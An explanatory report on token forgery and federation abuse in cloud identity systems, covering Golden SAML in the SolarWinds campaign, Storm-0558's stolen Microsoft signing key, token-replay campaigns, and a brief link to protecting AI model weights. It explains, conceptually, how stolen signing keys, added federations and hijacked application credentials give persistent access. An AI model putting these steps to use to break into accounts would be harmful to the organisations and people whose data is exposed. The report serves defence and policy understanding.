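# Token Forgery and Identity Federation Abuse: SolarWinds, Storm-0558, Midnight Blizzard and Access to AI Model Weights

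## How identity providers, tokens and signing keys control cloud access

Token forgery and identity federation abuse let an attacker reach cloud data without breaking into the service that stores it. Cloud mail and storage services seldom check passwords themselves. They rely on an identity provider, a system that checks who a user or program is and issues a token, which is a short signed message stating who the holder is or what the holder may do. A service that grants access based on these tokens is called a relying service. An attacker who can forge a token the service accepts, or obtain someone else's, can read the data as an authorized user would.

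Three espionage campaigns worked this way. In a campaign that came to light in December 2020, intruders who got in through SolarWinds software forged sign-in tokens with their victims' own keys. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. In an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in 2024, a group it calls Midnight Blizzard misused programs that held very broad rights in Microsoft's own systems. The same arrangement also protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, when AI developers keep them in cloud storage. A copy of the weights is enough to run the model.

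Organisations accept the risk because tokens let staff sign in once instead of once per application, and let administrators set the rules in one place. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describe tokens or something like them as "almost unavoidable" in current systems. They compare failing to protect the keys or check the tokens to giving attackers the keys to the kingdom. NIST (2026) replaced the draft with a final version on 15 September.

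### One sign-in, from password to file

Mara works at the Alder Institute (both are invented) and wants to open a spreadsheet in cloud storage. Her sign-in follows the general flow in the NIST draft.

1. Mara's browser asks the storage service for the spreadsheet.
2. The storage service finds no token with the request and redirects the browser to the institute's identity provider.
3. The identity provider looks up the sign-in policy for storage and asks Mara for her password and a second factor, in her case a prompt on her phone.
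4. Mara passes both, and the identity provider issues a token to her browser.
5. The browser presents the token to the storage service, which validates it and then consults its own access policy.
6. The policy allows Mara to read this spreadsheet, and the storage service opens it.

In step 5, validating the token establishes that the request comes from Mara, and the access policy separately determines what she may open. An attacker with a token in her name therefore gets the same access she has, which is much broader if she administers the system than if she is an intern.

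Half an hour later Mara opens her mail. The identity provider still has a session for her, so it issues a token for the mail service without asking her to sign in again. This is called single sign-on. Over the day she collects several tokens: an identity token that records who she is, access tokens for particular services, and perhaps a refresh token, which her software exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

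The institute's users, programs and settings sit in its tenant, one customer's separate area within a shared cloud identity system. The institute's identity provider may be part of that cloud system, or it may be software on the institute's own servers, such as Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), whose tokens the tenant is set to accept. The second arrangement is an example of federation, in which one organisation's services accept tokens issued by another system. "Trust" between the two is a setting in which an administrator has recorded the issuer's name and the means of checking its signatures.

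Two families of standards govern the format and exchange of tokens. SAML, the older, is an XML-based standard for passing signed sign-in assertions (its word for tokens) between an identity provider and a service. OAuth gives applications limited access by token, and OpenID Connect adds user sign-in on top of it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call SAML secure and proven but best suited to web applications. They prefer OAuth and OpenID Connect for mobile apps and for programs that call other programs, though they expect many agencies to run both families to support older systems.

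### What a token contains, and what each check rules out

Written out for a human reader, the token that Mara's browser takes to the storage service might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Alder Institute identity provider |
| Subject | User 48213 |
| Audience | Cloud file storage |
| Issued | 9 March, 09:02 |
| Expires | 9 March, 10:02 |
| Last sign-in | 9 March, 09:01, password and phone prompt |
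| Token number | 7731-0046 |
| Signing key used | Key 12 |
| Signature | A long number computed from all the lines above |

The signature depends on a pair of keys, two large, mathematically related numbers. The identity provider keeps the private key, or signing key, secret and uses it to compute the signature. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature matches a given text. Nobody can use the public key to make a signature, so the identity provider can safely give it to every relying service.

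This lets the storage service validate Mara's token without contacting the identity provider. The NIST draft contrasts the design with an older one, in which every application checks the state of each session with a central server. The central server can end a session at once, but it copes badly with very large numbers of requests and with services that belong to other organisations. Signed tokens handle both, but a signature made by an intruder with a copied key passes the same check as one made by the identity provider. Validation proves only that somebody had the signing key, and trusting anything else about the token depends on the assumption that only the identity provider has that key.

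Checking a token's signature rules out tokens made without the signing key and genuine tokens that someone has edited. To catch edits, the signature must cover the token's entire contents, which NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, part of its 2025 digital identity guidelines, requires. If the signature left out the expiry time, anyone with an old token could extend it by changing the date.

The issuer check rules out tokens from identity providers that the service has no reason to accept. It also prevents the service from confusing users of different providers that it does accept. Identity providers number their users independently, so another university may also have a user 48213. The NIST requirements therefore forbid a service to identify a user by the subject without the issuer.

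The audience check stops a token issued for one service from being used at another. Suppose Mara uses her institute sign-in for a small survey website. The site's operator now holds a genuine token with her number on it. If the storage service ignored the audience field, the operator could present that token there and read her files. With the check, only the survey site accepts the token, and a break-in at one relying service does not spread to the others, as it often does when people reuse a password.

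Expiry limits how long a copied token stays useful. The NIST draft recommends that identity and access tokens generally last no more than one hour. Expiry is especially important when a service never contacts the identity provider, because the service will accept a token until it expires, even if an administrator has cancelled it. The token number lets a service refuse a token it has already received.

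The last check is on key scope, the set of customers and services for which tokens signed by a given key are accepted. A large cloud company holds many signing keys, perhaps some for personal accounts and others for businesses or governments. A token's signature may therefore be mathematically correct even though its key should not be accepted for this tenant. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the final NIST report recommends that services verify the signing key, issuer, audience and validity period before granting access.

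Services get these checks wrong, and the errors can last for years. A storage service that skips the audience check still admits Mara and everyone else it should, so nobody complains. NIST's *Guidance for Relying Parties*, written for an earlier edition of its guidelines, warns that a broken check gives no outward sign until an attack, and advises operators to test the checks continuously. Operators can do this by presenting tokens that should fail and seeing whether the service rejects them.

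### Why nobody asks for the second factor again

The phone prompt came in step 3, before the token existed. The storage service has no connection to Mara's phone and cannot check her password. It relies on a line in the token recording that she signed in at 09:01, because the signature covers that line. Asking her again at every service would undo the single sign-on that the institute adopted tokens to provide.

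Anyone who holds the token after 09:02 benefits from the second factor that Mara passed, and anyone who can forge a token can fill in that line without a phone prompt ever taking place. A stronger second factor, such as a hardware key, makes step 3 safer but doesn't prevent either kind of misuse.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, like a cinema ticket. A bound token works only with proof of a further secret, or only for one session. In one version, which the NIST requirements call a holder-of-key assertion, the token names a key on the user's smart card, and the relying service makes the user prove possession of the card before granting access. A thief who copies the token but does not have the card cannot use it. According to the draft, most organisations are unlikely to adopt this, even for sensitive work, because users find it tiresome. The draft treats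 a newer technique as more promising, which ties a browser session to a key inside the user's device and requires no extra step from the user. Binding mainly protects against theft. A forger with the signing key could name their own card in the token, unless the relying service keeps its own record of which card belongs to whom.

### Programs that sign in as themselves

Every night at two, when nobody is awake to type a password or answer a phone, a backup program copies the institute's files. An administrator has therefore registered the program in the tenant as its own identity, given it a credential (typically a long secret or a certificate) and granted it the right to read all files. The program presents its credential to the identity provider and receives an access token whose subject is the program. It then presents the token to the storage service, which runs the same checks as it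 did for Mara.

In this example, the right to read all files is an application permission, which a program holds in its own name and uses without any user signing in. A mail app on Mara's phone, by contrast, acts for her and reaches only her mail. The backup program reaches everybody's files, and it has no second factor. Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that asking such programs to sign in again is often impractical. They suggest judging the request by its circumstances instead, such as whether it comes from a registered machine on an approved network and whether the program is doing what it normally does.

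An attack in October 2026 shows how much easier this route can be. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* relays Microsoft's account of a group that made more than 151,000 automated password guesses against 327 accounts without success. At the same time, the group tried stolen credentials for the software supplier ConnectWise's cloud applications, which many customers had admitted to their tenants. It tried these credentials at more than 2,250 tenants. The security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants, and sign-ins succeeded in more than 300. It is uncertain how many of those tenants were actually compromised and how the credentials leaked.

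### Four kinds of abuse

A forged token is one made by someone other than the identity provider, using a key or flaw that makes it pass as genuine. For example, an administrator who leaves the Alder Institute on bad terms with a copy of its signing key could make a token with the finance director's name and a record that she passed the second-factor check, then use it to open her files. Changing her password would not stop him, because the token doesn't depend on it, so the institute would have to replace the key. The SolarWinds intruders forged SAML assertions with signing keys stolen from their victims, a technique known as Golden SAML.

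A relying service should reject a token, even one with a correct signature, if the key that signed it is being used outside its proper scope. Suppose a company runs a photo-sharing site for the public and a records system for hospitals, each with its own signing key. If the records system checks that a signature is correct but not which key made it, a token signed with the photo key will open patient records. Storm-0558 needed both this kind of failure and a stolen key for consumer accounts, which it used to forge tokens, to reach government mail. If Microsoft's mail service had checked the key's scope, the theft would have exposed only consumer accounts. Galluzzo and Regenscheid put the loss at a single agency at more than 60,000 emails.

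An attacker who controls an over-privileged application can get in with a genuine token that passes every check. For example, a meeting-room booking tool needs only to read calendars, but the administrator who installed it chose a broader permission that lets it read every mailbox in the institute. Anyone who takes control of the tool can then get a valid token in its name from the identity provider and read the mail. The fix is to withdraw the excessive permission, which may have been granted years earlier. Midnight Blizzard used this kind of intrusion, and it resembles at least part of the ConnectWise attack, where Huntress saw an application in one tenant add itself to the highest administrator role.

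A stolen token is a genuine token copied from its holder and used by someone else. The three espionage campaigns belong to the other kinds, but ordinary criminals steal tokens in bulk. One well-documented campaign targeted Microsoft 365, Microsoft's mail and office service, and Huntress published its findings on it on 22 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) reports that many victims landed on a fake sign-in page that relayed everything to and from the real one. When they typed their password and passed the second factor, Microsoft issued a genuine session token, and the relay kept a copy. Other victims entered a code on Microsoft's own sign-in page at the attacker's prompting, which also gave the attacker a genuine token.

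The attacker then presented the stolen tokens from rented servers, in one case four minutes after the victim reached the second-factor prompt. Between 14 July and 22 September this produced 497 successful sign-ins. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) puts the number of compromised accounts at 97. More than 200,000 attempts failed, so fewer than one in 400 succeeded, though the published reports do not explain most of the failures. These figures are a minimum for the whole campaign because all 79 organisations were Huntress customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Widespread Token-Spraying Attacks Target Microsoft 365 Accounts* (2026).

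Stolen tokens expire, so the attacker used the first hours to get longer-lasting access. At 19 organisations, the attacker replaced the victim's second factor within three hours. Huntress also found at least 48 fake computers registered in victims' directories, which could help the attacker request new tokens. After that, the attacker no longer depended on the stolen token, and changing the password alone would not have locked them out.

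Some tenants refused the tokens. From 11 September the attacker worked from a new address and, in four days, completed hundreds of sign-ins at nearly 30 organisations. Another 1,052 attempts from that address were refused, all at four organisations whose administrators had set up Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of rules that can require a second factor or block a sign-in depending on the circumstances.

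## Forged SAML assertions in the SolarWinds campaign

The criminals who collected Microsoft 365 tokens in 2026 had to catch each victim signing in, which an intruder with an organisation's signing key does not need to do. In *Golden SAML*, a post for the security firm CyberArk, Reiner (2017) named this method and explained how such an intruder could enter every service that accepts the organisation's SAML assertions. About three years later, a Russian intelligence service was using it against US government agencies.

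### What the forger needs, and why the assertion verifies

Reiner's example was AD FS. Once an administrator at the Alder Institute records the AD FS server's name and public key in the cloud tenant's settings, the cloud accepts any assertion that carries that name and a signature matching that key. The private key is on a server in the institute's building, and the cloud accounts are safe only as long as it stays there.

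An attacker must therefore first break into the institute's own network and copy the private key. According to Reiner, control of the account that runs AD FS is enough to do this, without control of the whole Windows domain (the set of computers and accounts that an organisation administers together). The forger also needs a few details, such as the identity provider's name and the name of a user, which an intruder with this access can look up.

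Suppose the intruder has copied Key 12, the key that signed Mara's token. He can then write an assertion with the same fields as hers and sign it on a computer anywhere in the world. The signature passes because he used the right private key, and the issuer, audience and times pass because he filled them in correctly. Reiner suggests thinking of the attack as a forgery of the identity provider itself.

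The forger needs neither a password nor a second factor, because AD FS checks those at a sign-in that he skips. The service identifies the user only by the assertion's subject, so he can impersonate anyone from the finance director to the tenant's chief administrator. In some applications he can even name a user who does not exist. Reiner demonstrated the attack on Amazon's cloud, where the assertion also contains the user's role, so the forger could choose his own permissions.

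Amazon's cloud refused any assertion issued more than five minutes earlier, whatever expiry time the forger had written. The rule stops an attacker from using one assertion for a year, but an attacker who still has the signing key can make a new assertion each time until the organisation replaces the key.

Golden SAML is named after the golden ticket, an older attack on Kerberos, the sign-in protocol of Windows networks. In a golden ticket attack, an intruder who has the network's master key forges the ticket that proves a user's identity. That ticket gives access to services inside one Windows network, whereas a forged SAML assertion gives access to every outside service that trusts the organisation's identity provider.

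MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists SAML token forgery as T1606.002 in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attack techniques. The entry, *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), dates from 17 December 2020, just after the SolarWinds campaign became public, and gives that campaign as an example. It covers forgery separately from token theft. A forger can choose a token's rights and lifetime, while a thief is limited to the rights and remaining lifetime of the copied token.

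### From a software update to cloud mail

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Smith, 2021), the written Senate testimony of Microsoft's president, dates the first break-in at SolarWinds to the autumn of 2019. At a hearing on 23 February 2021, Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security firm FireEye, described what followed (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2021).

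In October 2019 the intruders inserted harmless code into Orion to see whether it would reach customers. They tampered with the build process, which turns source code into the finished product, and left the source code itself alone. The test worked, and between March and June 2020 SolarWinds sent out updates that contained a hidden back door. Customers installed them because installing updates promptly is standard security advice.

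Mandia said that the back door stayed inactive for its first 11 days so that nobody would connect its traffic with the update. It also looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. It was of no use to the intruders until it could contact them over the internet. The US Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, and according to Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, the malware there could not reach the intruders. SolarWinds' chief executive agreed that Orion did not need the internet for regular work.

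The intruders then chose a small number of networks to explore. Mandia could describe this stage firsthand because FireEye was one of the victims. There, the intruders first took keys, tokens and passwords so that they could sign in the way FireEye's staff did. They avoided the master administrator account that most intruders seek, and instead collected credentials that each gave access to one thing. Mandia compared this to a burglar in a hotel who ignores the master key and gets a key to room 404, then another to room 407. This took more work than wrecking the network, and it made each sign-in look ordinary.

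In some networks the intruders obtained the AD FS signing key. According to Smith, they used their high privileges in the local network to generate SAML assertions, which Office 365, Microsoft's mail and office service, accepted as proof of identity. This let them move from a server on the victim's premises to mail in Microsoft's data centres without breaking into Office 365 itself.

Once in the cloud, the intruders read mail and documents. At FireEye they searched for particular people and keywords, and they might spend three hours in the network one day and return a week later. Reuters (2021) reported that, according to Wyden's staff, the US Treasury was among the victims of forged assertions and the intruders accessed the mail of dozens of its officials. FireEye exposed the campaign in December 2020, after tracing a break-in on its own network to Orion. The US government later attributed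 the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which broke into Microsoft's own mail three years later.

### Two routes that do not need the victim's key

An intruder with administrator rights in a cloud tenant can add a second identity provider without touching the victim's AD FS. The intruder records the name and public key of their own server in the tenant's settings, and the tenant then accepts assertions signed with the intruder's key. MITRE ATT&CK lists this under the same technique number, since the result is again an assertion that names any user the attacker likes. Replacing the AD FS key makes a stolen copy useless but does not affect an added federation, which an administrator must find and delete. Unlike a copied key, the added federation is visible as a change in the tenant's settings.

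The other route is through applications already in a customer's tenant. In December 2020 Microsoft warned customers that the intruders might add their own credentials to these applications. An intruder with administrator rights in the Alder Institute's tenant could give the nightly backup program an extra secret or certificate, then sign in as that program and read everyone's files. The identity provider issues the program's tokens itself, so they are genuine, and the intruder doesn't need to forge anything after the first step. The program also keeps its familiar name and the permissions that an administrator approved long ago. Resetting every user's password or replacing the AD FS key would not remove the extra credential.

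An intruder could use forged assertions to set up both of these routes. An assertion in the name of the tenant's global administrator gives the intruder the rights to change federation settings or application credentials. After either change, the intruder can keep access without forging more assertions.

### How many organisations

The published figures for the campaign differ by a factor of more than a hundred because they count different things.

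| Count | Number | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that received the tainted update | 17,000 to 18,000 | Microsoft and the White House |
| US federal agencies that the intruders went on to compromise | 9 | White House, 17 February 2021 |
| Private companies that they went on to compromise | About 100 | White House, 17 February 2021 |
| Microsoft customers notified of a compromise | 60 | Microsoft |
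| Share of those customers where Microsoft saw SAML forgery | 15%, or about 9 customers | Microsoft |

Organisations in the first row had a back door on their networks, but in most cases the intruders never used it. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, made the same distinction, saying that the hackers had gained access to thousands of companies but that their espionage targeted "more than 100 or so" companies and agencies. The "thousands of organizations" attributed to NIST's 2026 report on token security fits the first row. It cannot be a count of organisations that lost data, still less of those where someone forged an assertion.

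Some victims in the smaller groups fall outside the larger one. Brandon Wales, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software, according to ProPublica. Smith believed that the intruders might have used up to a dozen ways into networks, including password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Some of Microsoft's 60 customers were outside the United States, in countries such as Canada, Britain and Israel, so the White House's figures do not include all of them.

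The 15% figure needs the most care because Microsoft used it to argue that forgery was a minor part of the campaign. Smith said that in the other 85% of cases, the intruders got into Office 365 with credentials obtained in other ways. But Microsoft could see only intrusions that reached its own cloud, not data taken from victims' local servers or forged assertions presented to other companies' clouds. Including the victims who lost data from local servers would lower the share, and including the forgeries used against other clouds would raise it. Smith warned that concentrating on the known victims would distort any analysis.

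Measuring forgery by its share of victims also gives the Treasury the same weight as a small consultancy. ProPublica reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and the National Institutes of Health, which was then working on COVID-19 vaccines, also lost data through this weakness. If these three agencies are among the nine or so Microsoft customers in that share, which Microsoft has not confirmed, the intruders used forgery rarely but on some of their most valuable targets.

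### Was it a flaw in Microsoft's product?

At the hearing, Senator Marco Rubio asked Smith when Microsoft had learned about forged identities and what it had done about them. Smith answered that SAML was an industry standard supported by many companies' products, and that the intruders forged identities only after they had gained high privileges in a network. He listed five precautions: moving sign-in to the cloud, securing devices, requiring multi-factor authentication, limiting each person's access and running up-to-date antivirus software. He said an organisation that took all five would have suffered almost no damage.

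Microsoft gave a fuller defence in its written replies to senators, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for the Record* (2021). It said that the intruders had exploited "no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service". The assertions worked as intended, because the intruders had gained the power to issue them. According to Microsoft, nobody had seen the technique in a real attack before, and neither the intelligence agencies nor the security industry had treated it as a priority. The company had therefore concentrated on the break-ins that come first, since an attacker who has taken over a network can do many other things with it.

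Reiner wrote in 2017 that Golden SAML was not "a vulnerability per se" in SAML or in AD FS. He compared it with the golden ticket attack, which vendors do not fix because the attacker needs administrator access first. Correcting the signature check would not have helped, because it was already working correctly.

Of Smith's five precautions, only moving sign-in to the cloud removes the AD FS key that an intruder could steal. The other four make it harder to reach the AD FS server. Once an intruder has the key, however, they do not change how the cloud handles a correctly signed assertion, and the forger skips multi-factor authentication. For organisations that stay with AD FS, Microsoft's written replies also mention keeping the signing key in a hardware module from which it cannot be copied. The company's own guidance and that of the US National Security Agency (NSA) already recommended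 this.

Wyden pressed Microsoft on what it had known, quoting a 2015 blog post in which a senior Microsoft employee called the signing certificate "the bedrock of security" for AD FS and wrote that anyone who got hold of it could easily impersonate the server. He also said Microsoft had confirmed to his office that it never warned the government about Golden SAML, because it had not seen hackers use it. Microsoft replied that its staff and the government's had learned of the technique at the same time, when CyberArk published it.

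ProPublica cast doubt on that reply in June 2024 with the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee. Harris said he had found the weakness while investigating a 2016 break-in at a US technology company, and had reported it inside Microsoft before CyberArk's post appeared. The team that handles reports of security flaws declined to act. As Harris recalled, the team reasoned that an attacker would first have to get into a local server, that this was the "security boundary", and that moving from there into the cloud did not cross another one.

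Harris then proposed a stopgap to the managers of Microsoft's sign-in products. Microsoft would advise customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, which let people reach cloud services after signing in once on the local network. Staff would have to sign in to the cloud separately, but a forged AD FS assertion would no longer get anyone in. Harris said a manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers to the weakness, and that the change would annoy the federal government, whose employees signed in with smart cards that would not work with the cloud under this arrangement. Microsoft was then competing for a very large Pentagon cloud contract and marketing the convenience of single sign-on against a rival, Okta.

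This account depends mainly on the memory of Harris, who now works for CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. Three former colleagues, who asked not to be named, remembered his complaints from the time. An official who worked for the New York Police Department confirmed that Harris had warned the force, which then turned the feature off. Microsoft did not dispute the findings, and said that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry's consensus. There is good reason to believe that the warnings reached Microsoft, but it is less certain that commercial motives decided the matter, because the managers concerned did not comment.

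CyberArk's experience gives some support to Microsoft's claim about consensus. Before its 2017 post, the firm mentioned its finding to a private group of about ten researchers from several companies, and many of them asked what the big deal was. But the post removed the best argument for saying nothing, because it explained the attack publicly and CyberArk released a working tool with it. After that, Microsoft's silence could only keep the weakness from customers who did not follow security research. Researchers at the security firm Mandiant notified Microsoft again before they demonstrated a similar attack in March 2019.

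In *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats*, Kurtz (2021), the chief executive of CrowdStrike, blamed "architectural limitations" in AD FS and urged Microsoft to remove them or change its approach to sign-in entirely. CrowdStrike had a commercial interest in making this criticism. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that cloud companies might be spending too little to prevent failures that are unlikely but would undermine their whole security model.

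Microsoft is right that nobody broke its software, and that an organisation that loses control of its AD FS server is already in serious trouble. But its critics are more convincing when they argue that the damage should not have spread so far. Microsoft sold the cloud as the safer place for data, yet customers who connected it to AD FS in the usual way made their cloud mail only as safe as one server in their own building. Many of them probably did not realise this. After the attack Microsoft advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on in AD FS, much as Harris had proposed three years earlier, and in 2022 it began to offer the long-term alternative that its managers had promised him. Microsoft evidently could have given this advice sooner, though federal agencies may have found it harder to follow because of their smart cards.

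No official body ever ruled on the dispute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to examine major incidents, did not investigate the campaign. *On the CSRB's Non-Investigation of the SolarWinds Attack* (Schneier on Security, 2024) discusses this omission.

### The risk since 2020

Golden SAML still works wherever an organisation runs AD FS and an intruder can copy its signing key. In *The 'Ghost' in the Database*, an article for Mandiant, Mathew (2026) ranks it among the most effective ways to forge an identity in Microsoft's systems and reports an authorised test in which Microsoft's cloud accepted a forged assertion in a top administrator's name. Microsoft told senators in 2021 that it had long encouraged customers to move away from SAML, but many kept it because older applications depend on it.

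Microsoft's main advice has been to move sign-in to the cloud. This removes the key that the SolarWinds intruders stole, but it does not remove SAML. Many organisations now use Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity provider, to sign assertions for outside applications such as payroll or customer records. Entra ID does not let anyone export the private keys it generates for this, but it does let customers import keys made elsewhere. Some do so because they want all their certificates to come from one source.

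In 2024, researchers at the security firm Semperis showed that an attacker who finds a copy of such an imported key, perhaps in a file on an administrator's laptop or attached to an old message, can forge assertions for the application that accepts it. They called this Silver SAML. An AD FS key usually signs assertions for every service connected to it, while an imported key works only for the applications that the customer has set up to accept it. The damage therefore depends on the application. A forged sign-in to a payroll system, for example, could do much more harm than one to a canteen booking system.

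## The stolen consumer signing key in the Storm-0558 intrusion

With one signing key stolen from Microsoft, Storm-0558 could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for companies and governments. The SolarWinds intruders, by contrast, had to steal a key from each organisation whose assertions they wanted to forge. The organisations that Storm-0558 spied on had never held Microsoft's key, so they could do nothing to protect it. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for personal accounts and had meant to retire it two years before the intrusion.

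Most of the public evidence comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board interviewed 20 organisations, including the US State Department, the FBI and several rival cloud providers. Microsoft cooperated fully, and the Board depended on this because only Microsoft could describe most of what had happened inside its own systems.

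### What the intruders read

Storm-0558 read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts, some of them on Hotmail. Most of the personal accounts belonged to people connected with those organisations, and at least 391 of the accounts were in the United States. Victims elsewhere included four government bodies, four educational institutions and three private organisations. Microsoft's count of 22 organisations replaces the 25 in earlier press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government*.

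The best-known victims were Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, all of whom dealt with China. The intruders also read the mail of Don Bacon, a congressman on the Armed Services Committee. The approximately 60,000 stolen emails mentioned earlier came from the State Department alone. By 19 June the department had found six compromised accounts, some belonging to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that month. It later found seven more.

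| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft creates the consumer signing key |
| September 2018 | Microsoft starts to publish consumer and enterprise public keys in one list |
| March 2021 | Microsoft misses its planned date for retiring the key |
| April to August 2021 | Storm-0558 has access to Microsoft's corporate network |
| 2022 | Microsoft's mail system starts to use the joint list |
| 15 May 2023 | First known access to a victim's mailbox |
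| 16 June 2023 | The State Department reports suspicious activity to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft revokes the key |
| 26 June 2023 | Microsoft discovers that the intruders' tokens carry the key's signature |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion |
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft publishes an explanation of the theft |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects that explanation |

The Board did not explain why the revocation came two days before the discovery. It said the intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The known dates, 15 May to 24 June, cover two days less than that, but Microsoft's logs normally went back only 30 days, so the intruders may have started earlier.

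Microsoft believes the group limited itself, weighing what it wanted to learn against the risk of discovery. The number of victims therefore reflects the group's interests more than the power of the key.

Microsoft first contacted Bacon by email, prompting him to change his password. He thought the email might be fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. The new password could not have kept out intruders using forged tokens. The FBI later told him that he had done nothing wrong and that the problem was at Microsoft.

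### A key that should have been retired

Microsoft runs one sign-in system for personal accounts and another, Entra ID, for organisations. Suppose the Alder Institute keeps its mail in Exchange Online and Mara also has a personal Outlook address. A consumer key signs the tokens for her personal mail, and an enterprise key signs the tokens for her work mail. Microsoft manages the two kinds of key separately, and neither should work for the other kind of account.

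The consumer system is more than 20 years old, and its staff originally replaced, or rotated, signing keys by hand. To rotate a key, the provider begins signing with a new one and, once the tokens signed with the old key have expired, removes the old key from the list that services accept. Microsoft automated rotation for its enterprise keys and intended to do the same for the consumer keys, but had not done so by the time of the intrusion. Meanwhile, staff still rotated the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently.

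In 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether because of a major cloud outage, which it linked to the manual rotation process. It had planned to remove the 2016 key in March of that year, but postponed this because of unexpected difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of their active keys. In 2023, services still accepted signatures made with the 2016 key, although Microsoft no longer meant to use it for signing.

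Microsoft's decision to stop rotating the keys is easier to defend than its delay in automating rotation over the next two years. Its engineers had just been through a large outage and had reason to pause the process behind it, since an outage hurts customers immediately and an old key does no harm until somebody steals it. But without rotation, a stolen consumer key could work indefinitely, so automating the process was urgent. The Board found that Microsoft did not give this work enough priority, and cited the episode as a troubling example of how the company made security decisions.

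### Why enterprise mail accepted a consumer key

Storm-0558 could use the consumer key on government mail because Microsoft's mail system did not check the key's scope. A service that receives a token from Microsoft should do four things with its signature:

1. Read in the token which key signed it.
2. Find the matching public key in the list that Microsoft publishes.
3. Calculate whether the signature fits the key and the text.
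4. Check that the key's scope covers the account that the token names.

A service that looks up keys only in a list of enterprise keys can safely skip the fourth step, the scope check. It rejects a token signed with a consumer key at the second step because that key is not in the list. The list has the same effect as the scope check in this case, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

Microsoft removed this accidental protection in September 2018. Customers wanted applications that accepted both work and personal accounts, so Microsoft began publishing both kinds of public key in a single list. A service that used the list would now get consumer keys too, and only the fourth step could stop it from accepting them for enterprise accounts. Microsoft updated its documentation to tell developers which keys to accept for which accounts.

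Developers usually check signatures with a library, which is ready-made code that they build into their own programs. Microsoft's library still confirmed only that a signature was mathematically correct and left the scope check to the developer. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), when the company's own mail system moved to the joint list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did the complete validation and did not add the scope check. From then on, a token in the name of the Alder Institute's finance director, signed with the 2016 key, would have opened her work mailbox.

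This flaw, like a missing audience check, had no outward sign, and Microsoft discovered it only during the June 2023 investigation. Microsoft then updated the libraries to check key scope automatically. It also found a design flaw in the function that the mail system used to issue access tokens, and changed the function to accept only tokens from the proper issuer.

Microsoft attributed the error to a wrong assumption by the mail developers. The Board put more weight on the libraries that Microsoft and its partners both used, which Microsoft had not updated to tell the two kinds of key apart. The Board's explanation is more fundamental, because if Microsoft's own mail team misunderstood what the library did, outside developers could easily have made the same mistake. How many other applications the key could have opened was disputed.

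Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 noticed the flaw. It suspects the group found the flaw by trial and error, because it had seen the group research Microsoft's technology and test ways around the company's security in trial tenants.

### An unsolved theft

Microsoft has never established how or when the group obtained the key. After the discovery of 26 June, its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including that the intruders had a quantum computer able to break the mathematics behind the signature and that an insider had copied the key as Microsoft created it. A team took each hypothesis and tried to show how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would notice another attempt. This work was still under way nine months later.

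The best lead on the theft of the key was an earlier break-in to Microsoft's corporate network. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile network company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device because of the engineer's expertise. After the purchase Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on the compromised device. The group copied a token from the device and replayed it to sign in to Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer. Between April and August 2021 it searched internal documents, particularly for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

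On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an account linking this break-in to the theft of the key. In April 2021 the consumer signing system had crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, for debugging. Software should have removed any keys from the snapshot, but Microsoft said that a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two operations, had let the signing key remain. Staff then moved the snapshot from the isolated signing environment to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where scanning tools failed to detect the key. The engineer's account had access to that environment. Microsoft said it had no logs of the group taking the key, but called this the most probable way it happened.

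Microsoft presented every step before the last as a finding and described its technical investigation as complete. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft finds Storm-0558 exploited crash dump to steal signing key* shows how readily the press accepted the account. The security firm Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* was more doubtful, praising Microsoft's openness but saying the company's post raised as many questions as it answered.

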